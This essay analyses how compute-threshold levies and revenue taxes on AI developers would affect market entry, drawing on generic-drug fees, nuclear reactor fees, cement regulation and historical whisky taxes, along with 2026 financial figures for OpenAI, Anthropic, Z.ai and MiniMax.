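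New York's law may still cover Anthropic, because it classifies developers and a single model above the threshold is enough. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But Kaplan expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A levy triggered by the size of one run would then miss much of that developer's spending on computing, just as a tax on final runs would.

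A threshold harms entry most when it applies to followers but not to leaders. Suppose an efficient leader can build a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a less experienced developer needs 2 × 10²⁶ to match it. A levy that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would fall only on the less experienced developer. A revenue test like New York's would exempt that developer while it is small, but not once it has grown enough to compete with the leader.

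### How many models pass a fixed line

More models pass a fixed compute threshold each year as computing gets cheaper and developers buy more of it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will pass. They projected the total computing available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year.

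| Training compute above | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

When applied to 2020 through 2023, the forecast's method gave ranges that contained the actual numbers. The forecast counts models, not developers. The 24 models above 10²⁶ could come from twenty developers or from six that released four each, and a levy on developers would affect entry very differently in those two cases. The forecast also assumes that the computing used in the largest runs keeps growing along with total computing. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that a leading developer can improve its models with smaller runs than outsiders supposed, so the figures for 10²⁶ may be too high.

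If the forecast is roughly right, a levy with a threshold of 10²⁶ would at first apply to a few leading developers and later to many followers too, even if the law stayed the same. A developer that plans to enter in 2028 should therefore expect to pay a levy that a similar company would have avoided in 2025.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The levy would stay on the leading developers, and followers could train larger models without owing it as the frontier advanced. But a developer's bill would depend on what its rivals do. If the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer with a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ owes the levy, but if a rival has just finished a run of 2 × 10²⁷, it owes nothing.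 Developers usually keep their training figures secret, so a newcomer could not work out the threshold unless the regulator announced it in advance.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

Lowering the threshold would cover efficient models but also bring in smaller companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026. In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone can miss capable models. He also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds.

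In October, Anthropic's draft of a federal safety bill began to circulate in Congress. Politico obtained the confidential text, and a company spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). On October 17, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the 10²⁵ threshold in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

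Sacks returned to the subject on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones. The dispute is about safety rules, but a rule that costs every covered developer about the same amount acts like a fixed tax.

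Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is within reach of a startup. At $2.25 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a run of that size costs about $22.5 million, compared with $225 million for one of 10²⁶. A levy or compliance bill of $5 million would add 22% to the cost of the smaller run but only 2% to that of the larger one. The comparison with leading models is weaker, because most Claude models released in 2026 exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, if at all. "Most of Silicon Valley" is also hard to reconcile with Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide by the end of 2028, many of them from the same developers.

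The effect on startups would depend mostly on what else the law required. If 10²⁵ FLOP alone triggered a $5 million levy, a startup would owe it before making a single sale. If the law also required revenue of $500 million, as New York's does, the same startup would owe nothing until its revenue passed that level, and the levy would then take less than 1% of it.

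## What happened in other industries that paid flat or per-unit charges?

New York's assessment is not yet in force, so evidence on how such charges affect entry has to come from other industries. Generic-drug makers pay flat fees, nuclear operators pay an annual fee that the regulator redesigned for small reactors, and whisky distillers once paid by the size of their stills. Economists have also studied how fixed costs and per-unit charges affect cement producers. The evidence is better on how firms rearrange their business around a charge than on how many firms it drives out.

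### Generic drugs: the same fee for every factory

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired. In 2012, Congress passed the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments, under which the industry agreed to pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about $300 million a year in return for faster reviews. Berndt, Conti and Murphy (2018) explain in *The generic drug user fee amendments* how the FDA and the industry divided this amount. One-time fees, mostly for applications to sell a new generic, covered 30%. Annual fees on factories covered the other 70%. Factories that make finished drugs paid four-fifths of the annual fees, and factories that make active ingredients paid the rest.

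The annual fee did not depend on output. In 2017, a finished-drug factory in the United States owed $258,646. That is about 0.03 cents per tablet for a factory that makes a billion tablets a year, and 2.6 cents for one that makes 10 million. Gil Roth, who headed a trade group for contract manufacturers, objected that a firm with one short production run paid as much as a huge factory owned by Teva, a leading generic maker. A factory owed the fee even for a year in which it made no generics, while makers of brand-name drugs could get their factory fee waived in that situation.

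The number of factories fell over the program's five years, while the fees rose.

| Type of factory | Number in 2013 | Number in 2017 | Change | Annual fee in 2013 | Annual fee in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished drugs, US | 325 | 255 | −22% | $175,389 | $258,646 |
| Finished drugs, foreign | 433 | 420 | −3% | $190,389 | $273,646 |
| Ingredients, US | 122 | 101 | −17% | $26,459 | $44,234 |
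| Ingredients, foreign | 763 | 688 | −10% | $41,458 | $59,234 |

The evidence doesn't justify blaming the fee for the whole decline. The FDA started counting factories this way only when it started charging them, so there is no earlier trend for comparison, and no similar group of factories was exempt. The size of the fee also doesn't match the size of the decline. Foreign finished-drug factories paid the most, but their number fell the least. Foreign ingredient factories paid less than a quarter as much, and their number fell about three times as fast. A flat fee hurts factories with the lowest sales most, so sales figures for each factory might still reveal an effect. But drug companies were already moving production abroad, and Berndt and colleagues don't regard the fees as the only cause of the industry's changes.

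The fees are an example of payers sharing a fixed budget. Between 2014 and 2017, the number of finished-drug factories fell from 748 to 675, and their average fee rose by 17%, from about $229,000 to $268,000. The total they owed rose by less than 6%, so roughly two-thirds of the increase in the average fee came from having fewer factories to share the bill. The number of factories rose by 24 in 2016 and the fee fell slightly that year, so the decline did not set off a chain of exits.

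Another fee shows how easily cause and effect can be reversed. An ingredient supplier can keep a confidential technical file with the FDA, and a one-time fee is due when a generic drug application first cites it. The FDA sets the fee by dividing a target sum by the number of files it expects to charge for, so a fall in that number automatically raises the fee. Between 2013 and 2017, the expected number fell from 700 to 369, and the fee rose from $21,340 to $51,140. Berndt and colleagues suggest that small suppliers may have left or stopped entering, and call for more research. The number may also have fallen because the fee is due only once per file and the early years included many old files.

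The flat factory fee most clearly affects how companies organize production. A drug company can avoid it by hiring a contract manufacturer, and a factory that makes ten products for ten companies owes no more than a factory that makes one. The fee therefore favors large shared factories. Many brands may come to depend on the same factory, so one breakdown could cause a shortage. The fee doesn't necessarily keep out small sellers, since a company can sell a generic without owning a factory. In the working-paper version of the study, a very large share of the companies holding approvals in 2017 had fewer than five, while a few had hundreds or thousands.

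Contract manufacturers also complained that nobody had represented them when the FDA negotiated the fees with the industry's trade associations. An industry lawyer suspected that large companies had helped shift the fees onto contract manufacturers. This is only an allegation, but established firms do have an incentive to support a flat charge that they can bear more easily than their rivals.

Congress changed the fees in 2017, partly to reduce the advantage of size. The new law moved much of the cost from factories to the companies that hold drug approvals. A company with 20 or more approvals pays the full company fee, one with six to 19 pays 40%, and one with five or fewer pays 10%. Contract manufacturers pay a third of the normal fee for a finished-drug factory.

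The tiers help small companies, but the fee still doesn't depend on sales, and one popular drug can earn more than six obscure ones. A company with one approval pays 10% of the full fee for that drug, while a company with 200 approvals pays 0.5% per drug. A sixth approval quadruples a company's fee, which could discourage companies with five from seeking another.

### Nuclear reactors: a flat fee with a smaller version for small plants

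The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges each large operating reactor the same annual fee. Companies later began designing small modular reactors. These produce far less power, and an operator can install several at a time. Without a new rule, each small reactor would have owed as much as a large one.

Under a hypothetical flat annual fee of $5 million, a reactor licensed to produce 3,000 megawatts of heat would pay about $1,700 per megawatt, while one licensed for 150 megawatts would pay about $33,000 per megawatt. The law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to divide its fees fairly and equitably among licence holders, and the commission's *Variable Annual Fee Structure for Small Modular Reactors* (2016) gives this requirement as the reason for a separate scale for small modular reactors.

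Under the new scale, the fee depends on the total licensed power of the small reactors at a site. A site with up to 250 megawatts of heat pays a flat minimum fee. Between 250 and 2,000 megawatts, it pays the minimum plus a charge for each megawatt above 250. Between 2,000 and 4,500 megawatts, it pays a flat maximum.

Under the commission's regulations, the fee depends on a site's total power, regardless of how many reactors it has, so dividing the same power among more licences doesn't lower the fee. A site with twelve 160-megawatt reactors has 1,920 megawatts in total, so it owes slightly less than one maximum fee. If each reactor had owed the full $5 million, the site would have owed $60 million.

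Even on the sloping part of the scale, the fee does not depend on how much electricity the plant sells. An operator whose reactor is idle for repairs owes the same amount as if it had run all year. Under a later version of the regulations, the annual fee starts only after the operator reports that it has completed startup testing, so a newcomer doesn't owe it while building its plant.

This case shows one way to design a fee, but it provides no evidence about how fees affect entry. The commission adopted the scale before any commercial small modular reactor was operating in the United States, and the annual fee is only one of the costs a builder faces. If companies build many of these reactors, the reason could be cheaper designs or higher demand for electricity rather than the fee.

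### Cement: a cost of entry and a price on carbon

Studies of the cement industry provide more careful evidence, although the first of the two here is not about a tax. In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to tighten the rules on air pollution. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) examines how this affected American makers of Portland cement, the powder that binds ordinary concrete. The amendments significantly raised the sunk cost of entering the market with a new plant.

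Ryan could not read this cost from company accounts and instead estimated it with a model in which cement companies look ahead when they decide whether to enter, expand or leave. The first step is to estimate how their decisions depended on market conditions, and the second is to find the costs that would make those decisions sensible. For example, if a market looks profitable but nobody builds a plant there, the estimated cost of building one is high. If companies became more reluctant to enter equally attractive markets after 1990, the estimated cost of entry is higher for that period.

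This is much better evidence than the count of drug factories because it accounts for demand and competition, but it still relies on comparing the years before and after the amendments. If companies also became more worried about future imports at about the same time, the estimated increase in the cost of entry could partly reflect that worry.

Ryan estimates that the amendments reduced the combined gains of cement buyers and producers by between $810 million and $3.2 billion. This estimate excludes the benefits of cleaner air, so it does not show that the amendments did more harm than good. It is also less direct than the estimated rise in entry costs, because Ryan first inferred those costs from what companies did, then used the model to calculate how the market would have developed with the old costs and the new ones.

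Ryan finds that established cement companies gained more from weaker competition than they lost, while cement buyers bore the loss. A conventional study would have added up what existing plants spent on compliance, concluded that their owners lost money, and missed the loss to buyers. In the five-developer market, the remaining four developers also earn more after a levy drives out the fifth.

*Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) simulates several ways of pricing carbon dioxide in the cement industry. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from both the fuel and the limestone, so a carbon price adds to the cost of every ton, and the total charge rises with output. The simulation uses costs estimated from the industry's past behaviour, but it predicts the effects of a carbon price rather than measuring them in companies that paid one.

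They find that a price covering the full harm from emissions can leave society worse off, for two reasons. The first is that cement markets have few sellers, who already charge more and produce less than they would with stronger competition. Suppose a ton sells for $100, costs $70 to make and does $20 of harm. The last ton sold is worth $10 more than its production cost and harm combined, so a $20 tax would prevent some worthwhile sales. In a market with many sellers, where the price would be close to $70, the same tax would mostly prevent sales that did more harm than good.

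The second reason is imports, which had recently supplied more than 20% of American cement, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* If only domestic producers pay, customers can switch to foreign cement, and some emissions move abroad instead of disappearing.

A government can deal with both problems while keeping the carbon price. The 2013 version of the paper examines production subsidies that offset part of the carbon bill, and border charges on imports. In an invented example, one plant owes $36 of carbon tax per ton of cement and a cleaner one owes $32. If the government returns $30 per ton to both, they pay a net $6 and $2, so the tax raises the price of cement much less, and the cleaner plant keeps its $4 advantage.

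The two cement studies do not settle whether a fixed or a per-unit charge is worse for entry. The charges differ in size, only the carbon price could raise revenue, and one set of results comes mainly from observed behaviour while the other comes from simulation. Together, the studies do support the view that a per-unit charge can do harm even though it treats every sale equally, because in a concentrated industry it can reduce output that was already too low.

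### American whiskey: a choice between the two forms

In 1791, the U.S. Congress' *An Act repealing, after the last day of June next, the duties* gave country distillers a choice between a fixed charge and a per-unit one. They paid 60 cents a year for each gallon their still could hold or, if they thought this unfair, 9 cents for each gallon they made. Distillers in cities, towns and villages paid 9 to 25 cents for each gallon of spirits made from American ingredients, depending on strength.

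A country distiller with a 50-gallon still therefore owed $30 a year, or less if the still produced very little.

| Spirits made in a year | Capacity charge per gallon made | Charge per gallon after choosing the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gallons | 30 cents | 9 cents |
| 200 gallons | 15 cents | 9 cents |
| 333 gallons | 9 cents | 9 cents |
| 1,000 gallons | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| 2,000 gallons | 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents |

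In theory, the choice protected small distillers well. A farmer who used a still for a few weeks after the harvest never had to pay more than 9 cents a gallon, while a distiller who ran a still of the same size all year paid much less per gallon because making more added nothing to the tax.

The 9-cent option required a distiller to record each day's output and every sale and buyer, and to swear that the book was accurate. This took about as much effort for 100 gallons as for 1,000, so distillers who chose it avoided a fixed tax but took on a fixed amount of paperwork. Distillers also had to pay in cash. According to the TTB, the Treasury bureau that now collects alcohol taxes, small distillers often paid more than twice as much per gallon as large ones. A gap of that size was possible between country distillers under the 1791 law, but not everywhere, because large distillers in towns had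 to pay at least 9 cents a gallon.

Large commercial distillers in the east generally accepted the 1791 excise tax because they could pass it on to customers who paid in cash. Bourbon Veach's *The Excise Act of 1791* (2024) recounts that many country distillers resisted and that Congress lowered the rates in 1792. Resistance continued and grew into the Whiskey Rebellion. Many distillers refused to pay, so it is hard to say how many the tax drove out of business in either its flat or per-unit form.

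### Scotch whisky: a tax on the size of the still

Scotland had already tried a charge on capacity without the option of paying by the gallon. From 1786, distillers in the Lowlands, the more industrial south, paid 30 shillings a year for each gallon of still capacity. The government expected this to come to about 6 pence per gallon of spirits (Glen, 1969, *An Economic History of the Distilling Industry in Scotland, 1750-1914*). At 12 pence to the shilling, that implies about 60 gallons of spirits a year for each gallon of capacity.

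Distillers responded by working faster. They replaced deep stills with wide, shallow ones that exposed more of the liquid to the heat. Some were only three or four inches deep. Officials had assumed that a still would run a few times a week, but Glen reports that a crew could empty and refill an eight-gallon still in under five minutes, and the reference work Spirits and Distilling describes 150-litre stills that completed a batch every three minutes by 1797. Around 1800, the four distilleries in Fife had stills that held only 214 gallons in total, yet they made over 200,000 gallons of spirits a year. That is about 960 gallons per gallon of still capacity, or 16 times what the government had first assumed.

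The government kept raising the rate to catch up. The table shows what the licence would have cost per gallon of spirits for a slow distiller working at the speed expected in 1786, and for a fast one matching Fife. There were 20 shillings (s.) in a pound, and "d." stands for pence.

| Year | Licence per gallon of still | Slow distiller's cost per gallon of spirits | Fast distiller's cost per gallon of spirits |
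|---|---|---|---|
| 1786 | £1 10s. | 6d. | 0.4d. |
| 1788 | £3 | 1s. | 0.8d. |
| 1793 | £9 | 3s. | 2.3d. |
| 1795 | £18 | 6s. | 4.5d. |
| 1797 | £54 | 18s. | 1s. 1.5d. |

By 1797, a Lowland distiller who still worked at the old speed would have owed far more in tax than the whisky was worth. Glen reports that legal whisky sold for 1s. 9d. a quart, or 7s. a gallon. Each rise in the rate forced distillers to work faster, and when they did, the government had a reason to raise it again. Distilling quickly at high heat also made the whisky worse.

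Whisky Magazine reports that fewer than a dozen Lowland distillers could afford to convert to the new stills. A charge that looked proportional to size therefore favoured companies with money to invest. The evidence that the licence caused the change in stills is strong, because the new design made little sense without it, and distillers and officials described the connection at the time. It is much less certain how many companies left because of the licence.

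Some of the largest Scottish distilleries closed in 1788, soon after Parliament raised the duty on Scottish spirits sent to England. But they also faced price cuts by London competitors, and the failure of the distillers' agents had exposed how heavily the trade depended on credit. Smuggling also grew. Highland licences were cheaper, but the law limited the size of stills and banned sales to the Lowlands. The boundary ran through the town of Elgin, so distillers on opposite sides of one street faced different rules. Highland whisky was still smuggled into the Lowlands, sometimes under armed guard.

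Many distillers left the legal market but kept distilling illegally. Nobody in Campbeltown took out a licence between 1797 and 1817, though the surrounding region had hundreds of illegal stills. Licence records alone therefore don't show how much distilling continued there.

In 1799, the government replaced the tax on stills with a duty of about 4s. 10d. on each gallon of spirits made for sale in Scotland. About 30% of licensed distillers soon quit, although the change in the form of the tax should by itself have helped small distillers. Annual revenue fell from over £1.6 million in 1798 to £775,000 in 1800. This was probably because the new duty was much higher. On Glen's figures, the Fife distilleries had been paying about 2s. 1d. a gallon, which is more than the licence alone would have cost at the 1797 rate but less than half the new duty. The switch also removed the tax advantage of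 distilling quickly, on which the surviving distillers had built their business.

A later reform had the opposite result. In 1823, Parliament cut the duty to less than 2s. 5d. a gallon, and distillers could get a licence for £10 a year. Scotland had 36 licensed distilleries in 1816 and about 260 in 1833. Some of the increase came from new entrants, but many of the new licence holders were former smugglers. Landowners and tax officers had also become more determined to stop illegal distilling, so the lower tax was not the only reason to get a licence.

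### What carries over to AI

The Scottish licence suggests a risk in taxing easily counted parts of AI development, such as training runs or chips. If a government charged a flat sum for each chip, developers would buy fewer, faster chips and run them around the clock. Companies with the most engineers and capital would probably be best able to do this. If the government then raised the rate to recover the lost revenue, it would hurt newcomers more than the developers that had cut their chip counts.

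Small AI companies can also rent models from frontier developers, much as small drug companies use other companies' factories. A startup that sells a legal research tool can do this and never owe a levy on training. A flat levy could therefore reduce the number of companies that build frontier models while the number that sell AI products keeps growing. Customers would still have many brands to choose from, but a fault or price rise at one developer could affect many of those brands. To judge the levy's effect on entry, a regulator would have to count companies that build models separately from those that resell their work.

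Smuggling is a less direct parallel for AI, because a frontier training run needs a data centre, which is much harder to hide than a Highland still. But customers can use a foreign developer's model over the internet, or download a free one and run it themselves. This is more like importing cement, except that cement is heavy and expensive to ship. A tax that only domestic developers paid could therefore lose its base faster in AI than in cement.

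Ryan's result applies more closely to safety rules than to taxes. Both can keep a newcomer out, but only a tax raises revenue. In the five-developer market, a compliance cost of 11 drives out the fifth developer just as a levy of 11 does, but the remaining four spend a total of 44 on compliance instead of paying it to the government. That spending may be worthwhile if it makes the models safer. Compliance costs can also fall as a company gains experience, while a flat levy stays the same until lawmakers change it.

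Another difference is that the cost Ryan measured fell on companies that wanted to enter, since the established producers had already built their plants. New York's assessment and reporting duties will also apply to established AI developers, so those developers should get less protection than the cement companies did.

AI models also become outdated much faster than cement plants. Suppose a government charges $10 million to approve each new plant or model. Ignoring interest, that is about $330,000 a year for a plant that runs for 30 years, but $10 million a year for a developer that replaces its model annually. The charge is therefore a much heavier burden in AI. But established developers have to pay it again for their next model, so their head start would be shorter than the cement evidence suggests.

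Slow change also makes it easier to tax the product itself. Once Scotland stopped taxing stills, officials could tax spirits by the gallon, a measure that stayed the same from year to year. The American law of 1791 set higher rates for stronger spirits. Inspectors measured strength with a hydrometer, a float that sinks deeper in stronger spirits because they are less dense. Regulators have no comparably simple instrument for measuring how dangerous a token is.

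## How large would a charge have to be to change the number of developers?

A charge removes a developer from the market when it exceeds the profit that the developer and its investors expected. Outsiders can't observe this expected profit, but they can use company accounts to compare a charge with the other sums involved.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. That loss excludes stock awards to employees, which were another $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The table compares OpenAI with Anthropic and the two smaller Chinese developers, whose adjusted losses come from 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026).

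| Developer | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted profit or loss | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–September | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | $300 million |
| Anthropic | July–September | $17.0 billion | +$2.5 billion | $509 million |
| Z.ai | January–June | $142 million | −$292 million | $4.3 million |
| MiniMax | January–June | $117 million | −$293 million | $3.5 million |

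The comparison is rough because the companies adjust their figures differently. Anthropic also counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales.

The last column gives an estimate of what each company would owe under Casar's bill at its starting rate if the bill covered all of the company's sales. The charge would add between 1% and 3% to the losses of the three companies that lose money. Anthropic would lose a fifth of its adjusted profit if it could not raise its prices. It has recently absorbed a loss of that size. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third.

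### Development and serving costs

A flat levy adds to what a developer must spend before it sells anything, so it is often better to compare the levy with development spending than with revenue. Epoch AI has separated the two main uses of computing at three companies, though it calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they come from press reports.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
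|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Computing for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing to serve customers | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Research and training computing per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

Growth can shrink this burden quickly. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $1.51 on computing of both kinds for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 55 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue ($8.945 billion against $16.286 billion), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

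A tax on revenue takes a larger share of gross profit from developers with thin margins. In the first half of 2026, gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells) was 17.9% at MiniMax and 26.4% at Z.ai, two of the smaller developers, according to 虎嗅网's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026). If neither could raise its prices, a 3% tax on sales would take about 17% of MiniMax's gross profit and 11% of Z.ai's. At the 40% margin reported for Anthropic in 2025, it would take 7.5%.

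However, these margins change a lot within a year, and a 3% tax is small compared with those changes. According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026), Z.ai cut its cost per token by 80% from the start of 2026, and its average price for access to its models more than doubled.

### The price of one training run

The cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips work and what they cost to rent:

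cost = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. That speed is about 40% of the theoretical peak of the H800, the Nvidia chip that Denain and Wu use for their estimates. They expect developers to reach lower speeds in practice. The table uses their ranges for speed and price, published in March 2026.

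| Actual speed (operations per second) | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10¹⁴ (35% of peak) | $1.50 | 80 million | $120 million |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁴ (25% of peak) | $2.00 | 112 million | $225 million |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁴ (15% of peak) | $3.00 | 187 million | $562 million |

Some developers train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which raises the chip's peak speed by about half and cuts the middle figure to $147 million. Newer chips make a run cheaper only if their speed rises by a larger percentage than their rental price. With chips that managed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run would take 28 million chip-hours, but at $5 an hour it would again cost about $140 million.

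The price of computing also depends on the type of contract. Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing describes computing bought under short-term commitments as costing "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. A newcomer with no credit history will probably have to rent on the more expensive terms. Suppose those terms cost 30% more, an invented figure, and serving customers at the multi-year price would take 60 cents of each dollar of revenue. The newcomer would then pay an extra 18 cents per dollar of revenue, six times what it would pay under a 3% revenue tax.

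The final run is only part of the cost of development. If final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of spending on R&D computing, as in Denain and Wu's comparison, a newcomer whose only final run of the year costs $225 million would spend between $1 billion and $2.3 billion on R&D computing that year. A levy of $100 million would add 44% to the cost of the run but only 4% to 10% to the year's spending on R&D computing. On the same assumption, the $5 million levy considered earlier for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would add only 2% to 5% to spending on R&D computing.

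### Three burdens compared

A hypothetical market has four large incumbents and one small entrant. Each incumbent has revenue of $40 billion a year, four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, and spends an assumed $25 billion on development, half the value of the computing that OpenAI committed to buy in 2026. The entrant has revenue of $300 million and spends $600 million on development, both close to double Z.ai's figures for the first half of the year.

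We now apply three charges: an equal share of a $20 million regulator's budget, a 3% tax on sales, and a flat levy that raises as much in total as the tax.

| Charge | Developer | Payment | Share of revenue | Share of development outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of regulator's budget | Incumbent | $4 million | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Share of regulator's budget | Entrant | $4 million | 1.3% | 0.7% |
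| 3% tax on sales | Incumbent | $1.2 billion | 3% | 4.8% |
| 3% tax on sales | Entrant | $9 million | 3% | 1.5% |
| Flat levy | Incumbent | $962 million | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Flat levy | Entrant | $962 million | 321% | 160% |

The flat levy is more than three times the entrant's revenue, so it would almost certainly drive the entrant out of the market. Each incumbent would pay $238 million a year less than under the sales tax, but only while the entrant kept paying. After the entrant left, a government would have to charge the four incumbents $1.2 billion each to raise the same total, which is what they would have paid under the sales tax.

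The entrant's share of the regulator's budget is far too small to change the number of developers. The regulator would have to spend $300 million a year for that share to reach even 10% of the entrant's development spending. If shares were based on revenue instead, the entrant would owe about $37,000 of the $20 million budget.

A flat levy well below $962 million can deter the entrant. If the entrant expects to earn 10% more than it spends on development, any annual levy above $60 million would make the business unprofitable. Charging all five developers $60 million each would raise $300 million a year, a sixteenth of what the 3% tax raises. A government therefore could not raise substantial revenue from a flat levy without losing the entrant.

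The faster an entrant grows, the sooner a levy stops being dangerous, provided the entrant survives until then. MiniMax's founder told investors in August that the company's annual recurring revenue, a projection from current business, had passed $800 million, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). A $60 million levy would take 7.5% of revenue at that level, compared with about a quarter at the pace of MiniMax's first-half sales.

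### Paying before the model succeeds

A levy on starting a training run falls due before anyone knows whether the model will sell, and the developer does not get the money back if it fails. Investors have to recover the levy from the successes. If L is the levy and p is the chance of success, then

extra profit needed on success = L ÷ p

To offset a $200 million levy, a developer with a 25% chance of success would need to earn an extra $800 million in profit if it succeeds, while an established developer with an 80% chance would need an extra $250 million.

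A developer that fails pays no sales tax. If each successful developer paid $200 million in sales tax, the average cost would be $50 million for the newcomer and $160 million for the established developer. If every developer instead paid the $200 million as a levy at the start, the newcomer's average cost would be four times as high, but the established developer's would be only a quarter higher.

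Risk multiplies every other cost paid in advance in the same way. A newcomer that spends $1 billion on development with a 25% chance of success already needs $4 billion of operating profit if it succeeds. A flat levy of $200 million raises that to $4.8 billion, a 20% increase, which is the same proportion it adds to the upfront spending. The levy is therefore a heavier burden than a $200 million charge collected only once there are sales, but no heavier than another $200 million of chips.

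A delay before the first sale adds to the newcomer's disadvantage. If revenue arrives two years after the levy and investors want a return of 20% a year, the newcomer needs $1.15 billion of extra profit if it succeeds. The established developer, borrowing at 6%, needs about $280 million. A profitable company may also be able to deduct the levy from its taxable profit immediately, which would reduce the cost from $200 million to $158 million at the 21% US corporate rate. A newcomer without profits can't use the deduction yet.

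The levy could fall due at release instead of at the start of the run, so that developers would owe nothing on projects that failed before then. If a released model has an 80% chance of making money, the newcomer would then need $250 million of extra profit on success, the same as the established developer.

### Investors who accept losses

Developers can pay a charge without using current profit if investors will cover it, and investors have covered far larger sums. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has completed an initial $11 billion of the round. For an investor who wants a 20% return, a levy of $962 million a year forever is worth about $4.8 billion today, or 0.4% of that valuation. It seems most unlikely that anyone would abandon the round over it.

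Anthropic has even less reason to worry about such a levy. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. On those figures, Anthropic became one of the two largest independent AI developers with a net outlay of roughly $10 billion. A levy of $100 million a year for five years would have increased that outlay by 5%. A company starting now would probably need more money, since its rivals would have far more computing power than Anthropic's did.

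Smaller developers have also found willing investors. Z.ai lost about $2 for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, yet by September its shares had risen to more than ten times their January offering price. A listed company like this could pay a $20 million levy by selling a few new shares. A startup that has not yet trained a competitive model cannot raise money that way, and a levy on entry is most likely to stop this kind of company.

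Incumbents can also use their money to undercut newcomers on price. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in AI, argues that technology companies understate the cost of AI by spreading the price of chips over five or six years when the chips last only one to three. A $30,000 chip counts as $5,000 a year over six years but $10,000 a year over three. According to the paper, this lets incumbents and their backers sell cheaply while they sign up business customers who will find it hard to leave.

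I would discount part of that argument. Progress in 2026 has contradicted the draft's forecast that model capabilities would level off, and the high price of short-term computing suggests that older chips have kept more of their value than the draft assumed. But the point about deep pockets does not depend on accounting. If incumbents hold prices below a newcomer's costs, the newcomer's investors must cover both the gap and the tax, and each added expense makes them more likely to give up.

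### Rivals that pay no tax

A per-unit tax costs developers little mainly because buyers pay most of it through higher prices, but this depends on rivals paying the tax too. If a developer abroad escapes the tax, a taxed developer that raises its price loses customers to that rival. It can also lose customers to a free open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

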